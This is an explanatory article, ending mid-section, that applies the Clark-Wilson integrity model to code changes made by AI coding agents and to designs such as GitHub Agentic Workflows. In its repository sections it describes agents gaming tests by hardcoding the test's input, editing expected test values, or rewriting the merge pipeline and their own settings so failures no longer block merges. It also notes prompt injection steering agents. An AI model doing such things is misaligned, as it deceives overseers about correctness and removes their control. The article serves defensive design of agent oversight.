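# Applying Commercial Integrity Models to Code Changes Made by Autonomous Agents

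## What is a commercial integrity model?

A commercial integrity model is a set of rules for keeping business records correct while many people use and change them. The best known is the Clark-Wilson model, which David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, presented in 1987 in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, reprinted the paper along with criticism from 38 specialists at a workshop held that October. Under the model, people may change protected records only through approved programs, no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive task, and someone checks the records periodically. Clark and Wilson had ledgers and stockrooms in mind, but software is also a record that many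 people change. Now that AI systems write and change software with little supervision, some security researchers have returned to the model.

### Fraud and error before disclosure

Security engineers usually divide security into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (the data is correct and changes only in permitted ways) and availability (the data is there when someone needs it). In the early 1980s, formal work in the United States dealt mostly with confidentiality. The Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book, described how a machine should keep classified documents from people without clearance. The machine labels every document, assigns every user a clearance, and checks both on each read and write. Like the read check, the write check is there to stop leaks. Without it, a user, or a malicious program running in the user's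 name, could copy a secret text into an unlabelled file.

Clark and Wilson argued that although disclosure matters to businesses, the main goal in the part of data processing that manages and accounts for assets is often to prevent fraud and error. Part of their evidence was that companies used three commercial security packages and thought them rather effective, even though the packages lacked mandatory label controls and had recently received C ratings under the Orange Book for that reason. This support is weak because it suggests that companies did not miss the labels but is little evidence of how well the packages protected integrity. Clark and Wilson themselves thought the packages would fall short of their own model.

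Clark and Wilson's better argument is that a permission has to name the program as well as the data. Under the Orange Book, a user who may write to a file may write anything in it. A business wants narrower permissions, so that a payroll clerk, for example, can change a salary only by running the program that processes a pay rise, with whatever checks that program contains. Clark and Wilson found no way to express this restriction in the label-based integrity schemes that Kenneth Biba and Steven Lipner had proposed earlier.

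After the workshop, Clark and Wilson played down the contrast between military and commercial security, since both need to protect data from disclosure and from improper changes. The workshop's assurance group, which studied how to gain confidence in a system that follows the model, also thought the term "commercial" was too narrow. The group listed configuration management, the control of changes to a system and its versions, among the fields where similar rules already applied.

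### Two bookkeeping practices

The model rests on two practices much older than computers. One is the well-formed transaction, which lets a user change data only in constrained ways that preserve its integrity. Bookkeepers wrote in ink for this reason. They corrected a mistake by adding another entry, so the ledger also served as a log, and any erasure suggested fraud. Double-entry bookkeeping is a more formal example, in which every change to the books has two parts that balance. When a firm pays a supplier $500, the bookkeeper takes $500 off the cash account and $500 off accounts payable, the record of what the firm owes. If someone issues an unauthorised cheque and enters only the cash side, whoever next balances the books will find that the two parts do not match.

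Separation of duty is the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive operation. Clark and Wilson gave the example of a purchase, which a firm can split into four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment once the other steps are complete. An employee who performs all four can order from a company that does not exist, record a delivery that never came and pay the invoice. Every entry has a matching entry, so the ledger balances even though no goods arrived. If a different person performs each step, the same fraud requires a conspiracy.

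The ledger in that story has internal consistency, because its records agree with one another, but it lacks external consistency, because they don't match the world they describe. A program can test internal consistency. Computers in 1987 seldom had sensors in the stockroom, so Clark and Wilson secured external consistency indirectly, through several people who each saw a different part of the purchase. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge text, describes how to check it directly, by counting the stock and comparing the money the company holds with the ledger.

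The most primitive form of separation of duty has two people repeat the same operation. Stronger forms divide the task among people with conflicting motives, or pick the people at random so that a planned collusion succeeds only by luck. The most basic rule is that whoever creates or certifies a transaction program may not run it on live data, so bringing a new kind of transaction into use always takes two people.

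### The nine rules

Clark and Wilson turned these practices into a model with four main terms. Constrained data items are the data that the policy protects, such as the accounts in a ledger. Unconstrained data items are data the policy does not protect, such as what a clerk types at a keyboard. A transformation procedure is a certified program that takes constrained data from one valid state to another, such as a program that posts a double entry. A verification procedure checks that all constrained data is in a valid state when the check runs, as an auditor does by balancing the books and reconciling them with the outside world.

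Five of the rules rely on certification, which is a judgement, usually by people, that a procedure or a list of permissions meets the policy. The other four rely on enforcement, which the system guarantees without anyone's judgement. UC Davis still teaches all nine, which appear in the April 2026 outline for *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026).

| Rule | Who upholds it | What it requires |
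|---|---|---|
| C1 | People certify | Verification procedures must correctly establish that all constrained data is valid at the time they run. |
| C2 | People certify | Every transformation procedure must take valid constrained data to another valid state. A security officer lists the data each procedure may handle. |
| C3 | People certify | The list of who may run what (see E2) must satisfy separation of duty. |
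| C4 | People certify | Every transformation procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. |
| C5 | People certify | A transformation procedure that takes in unconstrained data must turn it into valid constrained data or reject it, whatever the input. |
| E1 | The system enforces | Only the procedures listed under C2 may change constrained data, and only the data listed for them. |
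| E2 | The system enforces | Each permission links a user, a procedure and the data that the procedure may touch for that user. The system refuses everything else. |
| E3 | The system enforces | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a transformation procedure. |
| E4 | The system enforces | Only someone entitled to certify a procedure may change its permission lists, and that person may not run the procedure. |

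E2 defines a permission with three parts, which the label-based schemes could not express. Clark and Wilson pointed out that, strictly speaking, E2 makes E1 unnecessary, but they kept both because E1 serves internal consistency and E2 serves external consistency. E4 protects all the other rules. A user who could write, approve and run a new procedure would not need to break any of them, so E4 reserves the right to edit the lists for people who can certify and cannot execute.

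At the workshop, the auditing group wanted to delete rules E1, E4 and C3 as special cases of E2, and the assurance group thought C2 already covered C5. Another group saw no reason why any rule should always be left to people, and identified two certification rules that a system might eventually enforce.

### The induction argument

The rules support a proof by induction, which shows that a property holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. V(s) means that all constrained data is valid in state s.

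1. A verification procedure confirms the first state, so V(s₀) is true (rule C1).
2. Every certified procedure T preserves validity: if V(s) is true, then V(T(s)) is true (rules C2 and C5).
3. Only certified procedures can write to constrained data, so each new state is the result of applying some certified T to the state before it (rule E1).
4. Therefore V(sₙ) is true after any number n of steps.

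If a company's books balanced on 1 January and every change since then was a proper double entry, they balance today, so nobody has to recheck the whole ledger after each payment. Similarly, people examine each program once, and the system prevents anything else from changing the data.

The argument assumes that procedures run one at a time. Halfway through a payment, the cash account has changed but accounts payable has not, so a second procedure that starts then may end in an invalid state. Clark and Wilson addressed this in a footnote, noting that modern databases make simultaneous transactions behave as if they had run in sequence. The assurance group was more concerned, because the mechanism that does this adds its own procedures and data, all of which someone must certify.

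The model also assumes that nobody can bypass the procedures. A systems programmer who can edit the disk directly defeats step 3, and the workshop agreed that the model needs a trustworthy operating system underneath it. The assurance group looked at a range of secure systems, some on sale and some existing only as designs, and declared the enforcement of the E rules a solved problem.

The model also does not rule out collusion. Auditors certify financial accounts on the stated assumption that no collusion has taken place, and Clark and Wilson adopted the same disclaimer. A computer system also distinguishes user accounts rather than people, so it counts one person with two accounts as two parties. The only remedy Clark and Wilson could offer was more separation of duty, requiring two people to register each user.

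The rest of the argument depends on correct certification, the part the assurance group doubted most. Its spokesman questioned whether the induction was sound for anything but toy systems. The problem was the meaning of "valid". If it means only that the books balance, step 2 is easy to certify but the conclusion is nearly worthless, since users could corrupt the accounts in any way that left them balanced. If it means that all the records taken together are right, someone who examines one procedure and the few accounts it touches may be unable to tell whether the procedure preserves validity. The group challenged the authors to describe a large set of useful properties that hold for the whole system whenever each procedure preserves them locally. The objection leaves the induction's logic intact, but it shows that the proof can establish only the notion of validity that somebody wrote down.

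In their response, Clark and Wilson gave the verification procedure a larger role than the proof requires. A system with no data is trivially valid, so one could start empty and never verify anything. They accepted a commentator's remark that the check exists because people do not fully trust the rest of the method. Firms balance their books once a year even after twelve months of good controls, so a fraudster has to defeat two separate mechanisms. The assurance group questioned how separate the mechanisms would be, because programmers would most likely write the check to mirror the specification of the procedure it checks. Most specification errors are omissions, and a check written this way would have the same omissions.

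### The burden of certification

Clark and Wilson saw certification as the model's main practical weakness. They wrote that it is "complex, prone to error, and must be repeated after each program change", and they wanted future work to shift as much of the burden as possible onto enforcement. For example, many businesses require certain procedures to run in a fixed order. In the systems of the time, each program had to check the order by reading a control record, which put the policy in code that people had to recertify after every edit. If the system had stored the order as an explicit rule, it could have refused an out-of-order step without human judgement. After the workshop, Clark and Wilson called automating such human tasks probably the most important contribution anyone could still make to the model.

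Enforcement also has limits. A computer can verify that two users are on different lists, but it cannot determine whether their motives conflict. William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's at Ernst & Whinney, described a subtler failure in an IBM business application called AAS. Some applications on it had a built-in rule that no user could hold certain pairs of authorities. When a job needed both, managers gave the employee a second user name. They meant no harm, Murray wrote, but the controls were now "hopelessly confused if not compromised". A hard rule with no legitimate route for exceptions can damage the information that enforcement depends on, in this case which person is behind each user name.

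In their summary for Katzke and Ruthberg, Donn Parker and Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International reported that workshop participants found the model a useful first approximation, but not wholly consistent or complete. At the closing session, where the organisers allowed only negative comments, someone proposed calling it a coherent and useful foundation, but objections defeated even that description. Nobody had yet worked through a realistic example. The model was still influential. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, credited it and the workshop with drawing attention to a wide range of commercial policies that were alien to military thinking.

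### Repositories and coding agents

Software teams keep a project's files and the history of changes to them in a repository. The team treats one version, the default branch, as official. A developer works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. Automated tests run the code and compare the results with what the team expects, and often a colleague reads the changes. The pull request must be accepted before it is merged, which means adding its changes to the default branch. Merging already works as a mark of trust. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting, "merged", that limits what an AI system sees to content that has passed review and landed on the default branch.

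A coding agent is an AI system that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands with little or no supervision of each step. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* gives Kiro and Claude Code as examples, and says a single agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. Certifying a program again after every change was already a heavy burden when people wrote all the programs. Many teams put their rules for agents into plain-language instruction files, but these are neither certification nor enforcement, and agents frequently violate the rules, according to Sharma's *ContextCov* (2026).

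At the 1987 workshop, the group on identity verification suggested treating a software update as a transformation procedure that acts on a constrained data item, "the operating software". The group warned that such updates escape the hardware and software enforcement on ordinary transactions, and so require more human diligence and separation of duty. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, applies separation of duty to AI. In the paper's main example, an agent that has finished a feature cannot put it into live use until it collects signed statements from a testing service, a code-review service and a security scanner. A fixed policy then requires, among other things, passing tests, at least two approvals and no serious vulnerabilities. The design is a proof of concept, and it leaves open how well the principle works for AI agents in general. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access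 Control for Agentic AI*, count separation of duty among the classical principles that still apply, but caution that these principles were formulated for programs "whose behavior was specified, not sampled". A language model draws its output from a range of likely continuations, so the same request can lead to different actions.

Integrity itself is also attracting attention. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reported that the security researcher Bruce Schneier, speaking at the RSAC security conference in March 2026, said the field had neglected integrity for far too long and cited double-entry bookkeeping as a process that already has it. Schneier had made the case the year before in *The Age of Integrity* (2025), on the site Schneier on Security, where he wrote that there are no trustworthy AI agents without integrity. The essay revives an obsolete adjective, "integrous", for systems that have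 integrity, and calls for research into how to design them, measure their integrity and recover when it fails.

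## How do the model's parts map onto a code repository?

Suppose a company runs a payments service and one of its automated tests has started to fail. The test gives the service's date parser the text "03/04/2026", taken from a British supplier's invoice, and expects 3 April. The parser returns 4 March, so the company would pay the invoice a month early. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. This small job involves every kind of object in the Clark-Wilson model.

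### One fix, from request to merge

The developer describes the problem in an issue, which is a written request attached to the repository. The agent copies the repository to a temporary machine and reads the issue, the parser, the failing test and a web page about date formats. It edits the parser, runs the tests and opens a pull request. An automated sequence called the merge pipeline then processes the pull request. It builds the software with the patch applied, runs all the tests again, checks that a maintainer has approved the change, updates the default branch and writes an entry in the audit log. A scheduled job tests the default branch every night, and an auditor compares a sample of payment dates with the suppliers' invoices every quarter.

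| In the example | Part of the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The default branch | Constrained data | The company runs its payments from this version. |
| The pipeline definition, review rules, permission lists and agent settings | Constrained data | These control files decide what may reach the branch. |
| The audit log | Constrained data | Rule C4 requires a record that nobody can rewrite. |
| The issue, the web page and the agent's working copy | Unconstrained data | People or the agent can change them without passing any check. |
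| The agent's patch | Unconstrained data | It is input until the pipeline accepts it. |
| The merge pipeline | Transformation procedure | It is the only route by which the branch may change. |
| The nightly build and tests, and the quarterly audit | Verification procedures | They check the state of the branch after changes have landed. |

The parser on the default branch is constrained data, but the agent's copy is unconstrained because the agent can rewrite it freely. The agent's report that the tests passed on its own machine is also unconstrained, so the pipeline has to run them again.

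The tests are a verification procedure when they run at night and part of the transformation procedure when they run in the pipeline, where they help it reject bad input under rule C5. Because both procedures use the same test files, neither will catch a case that the tests omit, as the assurance group at the 1987 workshop feared. The tests also check only internal consistency. They can show that the parser's output matches the expected date, but only the auditor, who looks at real invoices, can find out whether the supplier writes the day first.

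Git, the most widely used version control system, provides part of the audit log that C4 requires. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes Git as append-only, with each commit, or saved change, identified by a hash of its content. But someone with enough access can point a branch at a different history. SLSA's *Source*, part of a security standard for software supply chains, therefore requires the hosting platform to record who moved a branch and when, and to refuse any move to a commit that does not descend from the current one.

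The induction argument also depends on procedures running one at a time. Two pull requests can each pass the tests alone and still break the service once both have merged, so some teams put approved changes in a queue and test them together. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a setting that requires every change in a queued group to pass all the checks. If a team turns it off, only the combined result has to pass, and the branch's history may include an invalid state between two valid ones.

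### Three permissions

Under rule E2, the permissions for the payments repository would include these three relations of user, procedure and data:

- (coding agent, open a pull request, {audit log})
- (maintainer, merge an ordinary change, {payments code, audit log})
- (platform engineer, merge a control change, {pipeline definition, review rules, permission lists, agent settings, audit log})

The agent may submit a patch, which affects no constrained data except the log, where it adds an entry. The maintainer may merge the parser fix, but the system refuses the merge if the same patch edits the pipeline. The platform engineer may change the pipeline but, under rule E4, may not use it to merge payments code. That last restriction will be hard to keep in a team of two or three people.

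These relations assume that the agent has its own identity. If it runs under the developer's account, the system cannot distinguish the agent from the developer, and the agent has all of the developer's permissions.

### Certified procedure or untrusted user

The first relation treats the agent as an untrusted user who submits input. One could instead treat it as a transformation procedure and write (developer, coding agent, {payments code}), where the developer runs the agent and the agent changes the branch directly. Someone would then have to certify under C2 and C5 that the agent produces valid code from any valid starting point, whatever the issue or the web page contains, including prompt injections, which are text that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. This is far harder than certifying a payroll program, because the same request can produce different patches on different days.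 The certifier would also have to repeat the work whenever the vendor updated the model or a colleague edited the agent's instruction file.

SLSA allows for this arrangement. It defines a "trusted robot" as automation that the organisation has authorised to act in explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and codebase nobody can influence unilaterally. An organisation may permanently exempt such a robot from a policy, for example by letting it merge changes without review by two people. The examples are Dependabot, which updates software libraries, and bots that move code between repositories. The definition suits a bot whose behaviour follows from its code, but it suits a coding agent poorly because a stranger who cannot change the agent's code may still be able to steer it by writing an issue.

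If the agent is an untrusted user, nobody has to certify it, so the company can replace the agent's model without repeating any certification. The integrity argument also does not depend on what the agent read, because the pipeline treats everything the agent submits as untrusted. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a product that works this way, in which the agent has read-only access and must ask separate jobs to make its changes.

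The drawback is that the mapping now depends mostly on C5. A payroll program can reject a salary that is negative or far too large, but no pipeline can establish that an arbitrary patch handles every payment correctly. An agent could "fix" the parser by returning 3 April for the exact text in the test and leaving every other date wrong, and the tests would pass. The pipeline can certify only that the code builds and passes the existing tests, and that a maintainer approved it. The assurance group's old objection about the meaning of "valid" applies here. Even so, treating the agent as an untrusted user is the better choice, since people can at least inspect a pipeline and state what it guarantees.

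### When the ledger contains the accounting program

In bookkeeping, a clerk may post a wrong entry, but no entry changes how the accounting program posts the next one. In a code repository, one patch can edit the payments code, the tests that check it, the pipeline that merges it and often the lists of who must approve it. The agent's own settings may also be in the repository, in which case an agent that can change the repository may be able to change the rules it must follow.

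This breaks the proof by induction. The original version relied on a fixed set of certified procedures, but here the set depends on the state of the repository. Let P(s) be the procedures that the files in state s define, let K be the procedures that people have certified, and let V(s) mean that the payments code is valid in state s. The argument now starts as follows:

1. The first state is valid and defines only certified procedures: V(s₀) is true and P(s₀) ⊆ K.
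2. Every certified procedure preserves validity: if V(s) is true and T is in K, then V(T(s)) is true.
3. Each new state results from a procedure that the current state defines: sₙ₊₁ = T(sₙ) for some T in P(sₙ).

These premises prove V(s₁), because the first procedure comes from P(s₀) and people have certified everything in that set. The premises do not prove V(s₂). Suppose the agent's patch corrects the parser and also edits the pipeline so that a failed test no longer stops a merge. The payments code in s₁ is valid, but P(s₁) contains a merge procedure that nobody has certified. If the next patch breaks the parser and fails the tests, the pipeline merges it anyway, and V(s₂) is false even though both changes went through the procedure that the repository defined at the time.

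The missing premise is that every change to the set of procedures is itself certified:

4. If V(s) is true and P(s) ⊆ K, then P(T(s)) ⊆ K for every T in P(s).

The induction then covers two claims together, that V(sₙ) is true and that P(sₙ) ⊆ K. Clark and Wilson did not need to state this for a ledger, because clerks could not edit the programs and E4 protected the permission lists.

Extending "valid" to cover the control files would make the fourth premise unnecessary, but whoever certifies the merge pipeline under the second premise would then have to show that it rejects every patch that introduces a bad procedure. No program can decide in general whether another program preserves validity, so a person would have to check every patch.

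SLSA has its own version of the induction, called control continuity. An organisation that claims a control, such as mandatory testing, must name the revision from which the control applied, and the claim doesn't cover earlier revisions. If a change lands while the control is switched off, even for an afternoon, continuity has to start again from a new revision. Continuity doesn't show that the control was effective, because under SLSA organisations need only document what their controls mean.

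### Separating control files from ordinary files

Dividing the repository is a simpler way to secure the fourth premise. Each state s is split into ordinary files o and control files c, so that s = (o, c), and the procedures depend only on c. An ordinary merge takes (o, c) to (o′, c). Because c is unchanged, P is too, and the fourth premise holds automatically. The system can enforce this by checking the file paths in a patch against a list, without analyzing the code. A control merge takes (o, c) to (o, c′), and a person must certify the new procedures before the merge. Clark and Wilson wanted to move work from certification to enforcement, and the split does this for every patch that leaves c unchanged.

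GitHub already sells something close to this. By default, the system described in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* refuses an agent's patch if it touches agent instruction files, the manifests that list a program's libraries, or anything in the directory that holds pipelines and review rules. A team can have such patches sent to a person instead, or lift the restriction. It can also list the files the agent may change, and a patch then has to satisfy both that list and the restriction on protected files. GitHub's *About rulesets* describes a similar write-time check, available for private and internal repositories, that blocks any push that changes the paths a team names.

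The default list doesn't include tests. In the payments example, the agent could change the expected date to 4 March, and the system would treat the patch as ordinary. Protecting all tests would prevent this, but it would also stop agents from writing new ones, which many teams want them to do. The company could instead limit the agent to the parser's directory, making the failing test a control file while this job runs.

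The split also fails if a change can supply the rules used to test it. The third premise says that the procedure comes from the current state, P(sₙ), but GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that an ordinary pull request runs the pipeline file from the proposed merged version. A patch that edits the test pipeline is therefore tested by the pipeline as edited. For patches from outsiders, GitHub limits the damage by withholding passwords and write access from the run, but this protects the company's secrets more than the test result.

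An alternative trigger, pull_request_target, takes the pipeline file from the default branch, which is the behaviour the induction needs. From 8 December 2025, GitHub extended this to pull requests aimed at other branches, where an outdated pipeline might survive (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). But the trigger also gives the run access to secrets, and developers often add a step that runs code from the pull request, which exposes those secrets to the code's author. This mistake has caused several supply-chain compromises, and GitHub set 2 December 2026 as the date for blocking the trigger in public repositories that have no policy of their own.

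Review rules are better protected. A code owners file lists who is responsible for which files, and administrators can require an owner's approval before a merge. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the platform reads the version of this file on the branch the pull request would merge into, so a patch cannot change who reviews it. However, anyone with write access may propose an edit to the file, and GitHub advises giving the file itself an owner, which applies the fourth premise to one file.

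### Which files are control files?

A list of file names is only a first guess at c. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied approvals that cover a single file, such as a deployment script, even though the approved run also reads other files. In the ordinary development history of 20 public repositories, 542 commits changed a file that the approved run reads, and 296 of them (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. Excluding one repository that strongly affects this figure lowers it to 43.6%, which is still a large share for a control to miss. In one demonstration, Hossen changed one line in a repository's settings file, which lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The repository's policy program was unchanged, so a check on that program did not detect the change.

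Hossen proposes approving the whole set of files that a run is configured to read. Finding that set is difficult even for people, and Hossen dropped seven of 30 candidate sets because the audit could not complete them. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code were inconsistent. They included every required file in 59 of 62 attempts, but 16 attempts at one deployment produced five different sets, and two of those attempts left out all 42 files describing the cloud infrastructure. Hossen concludes that the system should take the set from something it can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of its inputs, and treat the agent's answer as a proposal. An approval meant to last while the repository changes would then need renewing at about one commit in ten, which seems acceptable.

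Hossen's definition needs an adjustment for the payments example. A test run reads the date parser, and the parser determines the result, so the definition would make the parser a control file and no agent could ever fix it. The company has to distinguish the files that set the standard from the file being tested. Because the pipeline executes the agent's patch to test it, the company also has to run the parser where the patched code cannot alter the recorded test result.

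### Two similar mappings from 2026

Other researchers have reached parts of this mapping from different starting points. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, starts from software supply chains and focuses on protecting the agent's configuration. The paper's program, Rel(AI)Build, compares each agent definition with a stored hash before installing it, refuses definitions that request more tools than their permission tier allows, and requires feature work to go through fixed phases with human approval at several points. Ordinary code does all the checking because, Madatha argues, one unpredictable component cannot reliably control another. In the model's terms, Rel(AI)Build is mostly a set of enforcement rules for control files.

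Madatha's survey of 10,008 public repositories suggests that few teams manage these files closely. Of 6,145 agent configuration files, 58% had never changed since someone first saved them, compared with 14% of pipeline files. Agent files are newer, which explains part of the gap, but they also changed less often (0.4 times per month, against 0.6 for pipeline files). Madatha's headline finding, that 10.1% of configuration files are exact copies of files in other, independent repositories, is weaker evidence about agents because it covers 24,436 pipeline files and only 6,145 agent files.

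Rel(AI)Build differs from the Clark-Wilson mapping mainly in how much it leaves to the agent. The agent records which files it changed for which requirement, whereas rule C4 assigns logging to the certified procedure. A later check can flag an unrecorded edit but cannot prevent it. The default key that protects the list of installed definitions is stored on the developer's machine, where any program running under the same account can read it and forge a valid stamp. Madatha acknowledges both limits. The paper also calls the audit log hash-chained, but as described, each line carries a hash of only its own content, so the check would not detect the deletion of a whole line.

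Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, is closer to the mapping above, since it treats everything an agent produces as a claim and asks when a team may act on it. Clark and Wilson certify a procedure once and then trust its results. Koch instead wants evidence for each change, tied to the exact commit and to a fixed version of the policy. Each source of evidence has a list of properties it can establish, and the system rejects any claim beyond that list:

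trusted properties = claimed properties ∩ properties the source may establish

A unit test can show that the parser returns 3 April, for example, but not that a person approved the patch. A pass does not cancel a failure for the same claim, so if the evidence shows that an unreliable test failed once and then passed, the claim remains unproven. This rule cannot catch a failure that is missing from the evidence. Just before the merge, the system checks that the commit, policy and approvals are still the ones it examined.

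Koch handles the fourth premise through timing. The system freezes the requirements and acceptance criteria once checking begins, and it keeps the accepted policy where the agent cannot write to it. Anyone may propose a new rule, but someone with authority must review it, and it applies only to later changes. This deals with the tests more neatly than a list of paths does. The expected date of 3 April stays fixed while the system judges the parser patch, and the agent can still propose other tests for the future.

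The design has a weaker substitute for a verification procedure. It rechecks a piece of evidence when something the evidence depends on changes, but has no equivalent of balancing the whole ledger once a year. The reference software shows that a program can apply the rules to prepared cases, but Koch has not yet tested the rules with live coding agents or measured their effect on defects. Koch also excludes mistaken requirements from the threats the design addresses. If the supplier writes the month first, a patch that makes the parser return 3 April could pass every gate, and the company would pay the invoice a month late.

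## Can an agent's work pass through a certified procedure?

If a coding agent is an untrusted user, the procedure that receives its work must satisfy rule C5, which requires it to turn every possible input into valid constrained data or reject it. A payroll program, for example, has to respond correctly to typical entries and to anything else a clerk could type, including a blank line or a page of nonsense.

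### Certifying a filter instead of the model

Nobody at the payments company could certify the agent itself to this standard. A certifier can read a payroll program's code, sort all possible inputs into a manageable number of cases and check each one. A language model computes its output from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody knows how to sort all possible texts into cases in which the model is guaranteed to behave correctly.

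Trials cannot replace certification. If the agent handled 10,000 random issues without a mistake, the company could be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate on similar issues was below about 0.03%. But C5 allows no failures, and the estimate would not cover issues written to mislead the agent, because those are not chosen at random.

The company can instead certify a program that receives the agent's output. Let A(x) be the request that the agent makes after reading x, and let F be a filter that either passes on a request or rejects it. Suppose a certifier establishes the following:

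for every text y, F(y) is either a permitted request or a rejection.

Then F(A(x)) is a permitted request or a rejection for every x, because A(x) is itself a text. This holds for any A, provided that "permitted" is defined so that a short program can check it completely. F must also be the agent's only route to the repository, as E1 requires.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows, stage by stage

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product whose agent has read-only access, follows this pattern. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a post from March 2026, explains the design. Its starting assumption is that an agent will try to change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. In the payments example, a run would go like this:

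1. A developer writes a workflow file that lists what the agent may request, such as one pull request per run. A compiler converts the file into a pipeline. In strict mode, it refuses any workflow that gives the agent write permission.
2. The agent runs in an isolated container, behind a firewall and with a read-only credential. It reads the issue, edits its own copy of the parser and runs the tests.
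3. The agent asks for a pull request through a tool. The tool checks the form of the request and adds it to a file, but changes nothing on GitHub.
4. After the agent has stopped, a separate job collects the file and puts each request through a series of checks.
5. If the request passes, a job with narrow permissions applies the agent's patch to a new branch and opens the pull request.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the order of the checks, which cover the form of the request, the number of requests of each type, the text, the links, the target repository, and any reference to an item that does not exist yet. A request that fails any check must never reach the GitHub API.

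| Part of the product | Rule | How they correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the workflow file | C2, C3 | People judge which operations this agent should have. |
| Check on whoever triggers the workflow | E3 | The system looks up the person's role before the agent starts. |
| Read-only agent | E1 | The agent cannot change the repository except through the later jobs. |
| List of permitted operations and repositories | E2 | Each entry links a workflow, an operation and the data it may affect. |
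| Checks on stored requests | C5 | The job cleans up or rejects whatever the agent has written. |
| Logs at the firewall, the model connection and the tools | C4 | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did. |

C5 allows a procedure either to repair its input or to reject it, and the product does both. It removes links to unapproved websites and keeps the rest of the text. If the agent asks for two pull requests when the limit is one, the job rejects both.

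The match is less close elsewhere. C4 requires an append-only log, so the company must store its logs where nobody can rewrite them. E4 protects the permission lists, but anyone who controls the source repository can rewrite the workflow file and raise its limits. GitHub acknowledges this risk and recommends branch protection and code review. The specification is also a working draft of requirements, so someone still has to certify that the software meets them.

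Even a deterministic filter may guarantee less than its name suggests. The product scans text for strings that look like passwords or access keys, but GitHub notes that new formats can evade the scan. A certifier could truthfully state only that the output contains none of the listed patterns, because it might still contain secrets in other formats.

One stage does not fit C5 at all because it uses a second AI model, which nobody can certify any more than the agent. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that this model checks the stored requests and the patch for leaked secrets and malicious code before the write jobs start. The argument still holds because the model has no write access and can only pass or block what the agent produced. Any request that gets past both the model and the filters would also have got past the filters alone. The company can use the model as an extra safeguard,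 as long as it bases its guarantee only on the filters.

### A permitted change can still be wrong

Suppose the agent fixes the date parser by making it read the day first for every supplier. The failing test now passes, but the company also has an American supplier, for whom "03/04/2026" means 4 March, and will now pay that supplier's invoice a month late.

The pull request meets every condition. The agent has asked for only one pull request, the patch changes one ordinary source file and is far below GitHub's default limits of 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes, and the description contains no suspicious links. The procedure has correctly certified that the pull request is well formed and that this agent may open it, but not that the code is right. GitHub's specification lists among the remaining risks that an agent may produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within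 its limits.

That is an acceptable guarantee for opening a pull request, since a proposal doesn't change the payments code. The merge pipeline has to do the harder work. By default, pull requests that the product creates do not start the automated tests unless the company configures a trigger, so a maintainer could see no failures because no tests ran. If colleagues have changed the default branch in the meantime, the job tries to apply the patch to the newer version, which the agent never tested.

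GitHub also offers an experimental operation that merges a pull request automatically once it passes the company's policy gates. With this on, an agent's request can change the payments code with no further human decision, so the gates have to satisfy C5 for the code itself.

### What a checker can decide about code

No algorithm can work out what every possible patch does, so a pipeline cannot solve the problem that way. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly whether a program ever pays an invoice late. Given any program Q that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs Q and then pays an invoice late. The new program pays late if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could also decide whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs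 compute.

These theorems rule out a checker that takes any program as input, always gives an answer and is always right. Practical checkers give up one of these features. A type checker, for instance, can guarantee that the parser returns either a date or an error, but it rejects some programs that would have worked because it cannot verify that they would. Checks on file paths and patch size always give the right answer because they examine only the text of the patch, not its behaviour.

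The company could also move the date formats into a table with one row per supplier and let the agent edit only that table. A short program could then confirm that a patch changes a single row, that the row names a real supplier, and that the entry is either "day first" or "month first". This would have stopped the bad fix above, because the agent could not have changed the American supplier's format while correcting the British one. The program still could not confirm that the supplier uses the format entered. Restricting the agent this way also works only for changes that people have anticipated, and many software tasks need new code.

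### Proof-carrying code

A program that cannot discover whether code is safe may still be able to check a proof that it is. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this idea to the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run code inside it must attach a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), developed the method further. It has four steps:

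1. The consumer, who will run the code, publishes the policy. It defines which operations are safe and what must be true when the code starts and finishes.
2. The producer writes the code and derives a verification condition from it. This is a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The producer then proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
3. The consumer derives the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes it.
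4. If the check succeeds, the consumer runs the code as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

The consumer itself derives the formula in step 3, so a producer cannot substitute a proof about another program. Tampering with the code or the proof either makes the check fail or leaves code that still obeys the policy. The consumer has to trust the policy and the checking software, but not the producer. Necula estimated that a simple proof checker would take only a couple of pages of code.

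In the Clark-Wilson model's terms, this turns certification into enforcement. People certify the policy and the checker once, and the system can then admit any number of new or changed programs without a person certifying each one for the properties the policy covers.

For the date parser, the policy might be:

for every supplier s and every date d, parse(s, write(s, d)) = d.

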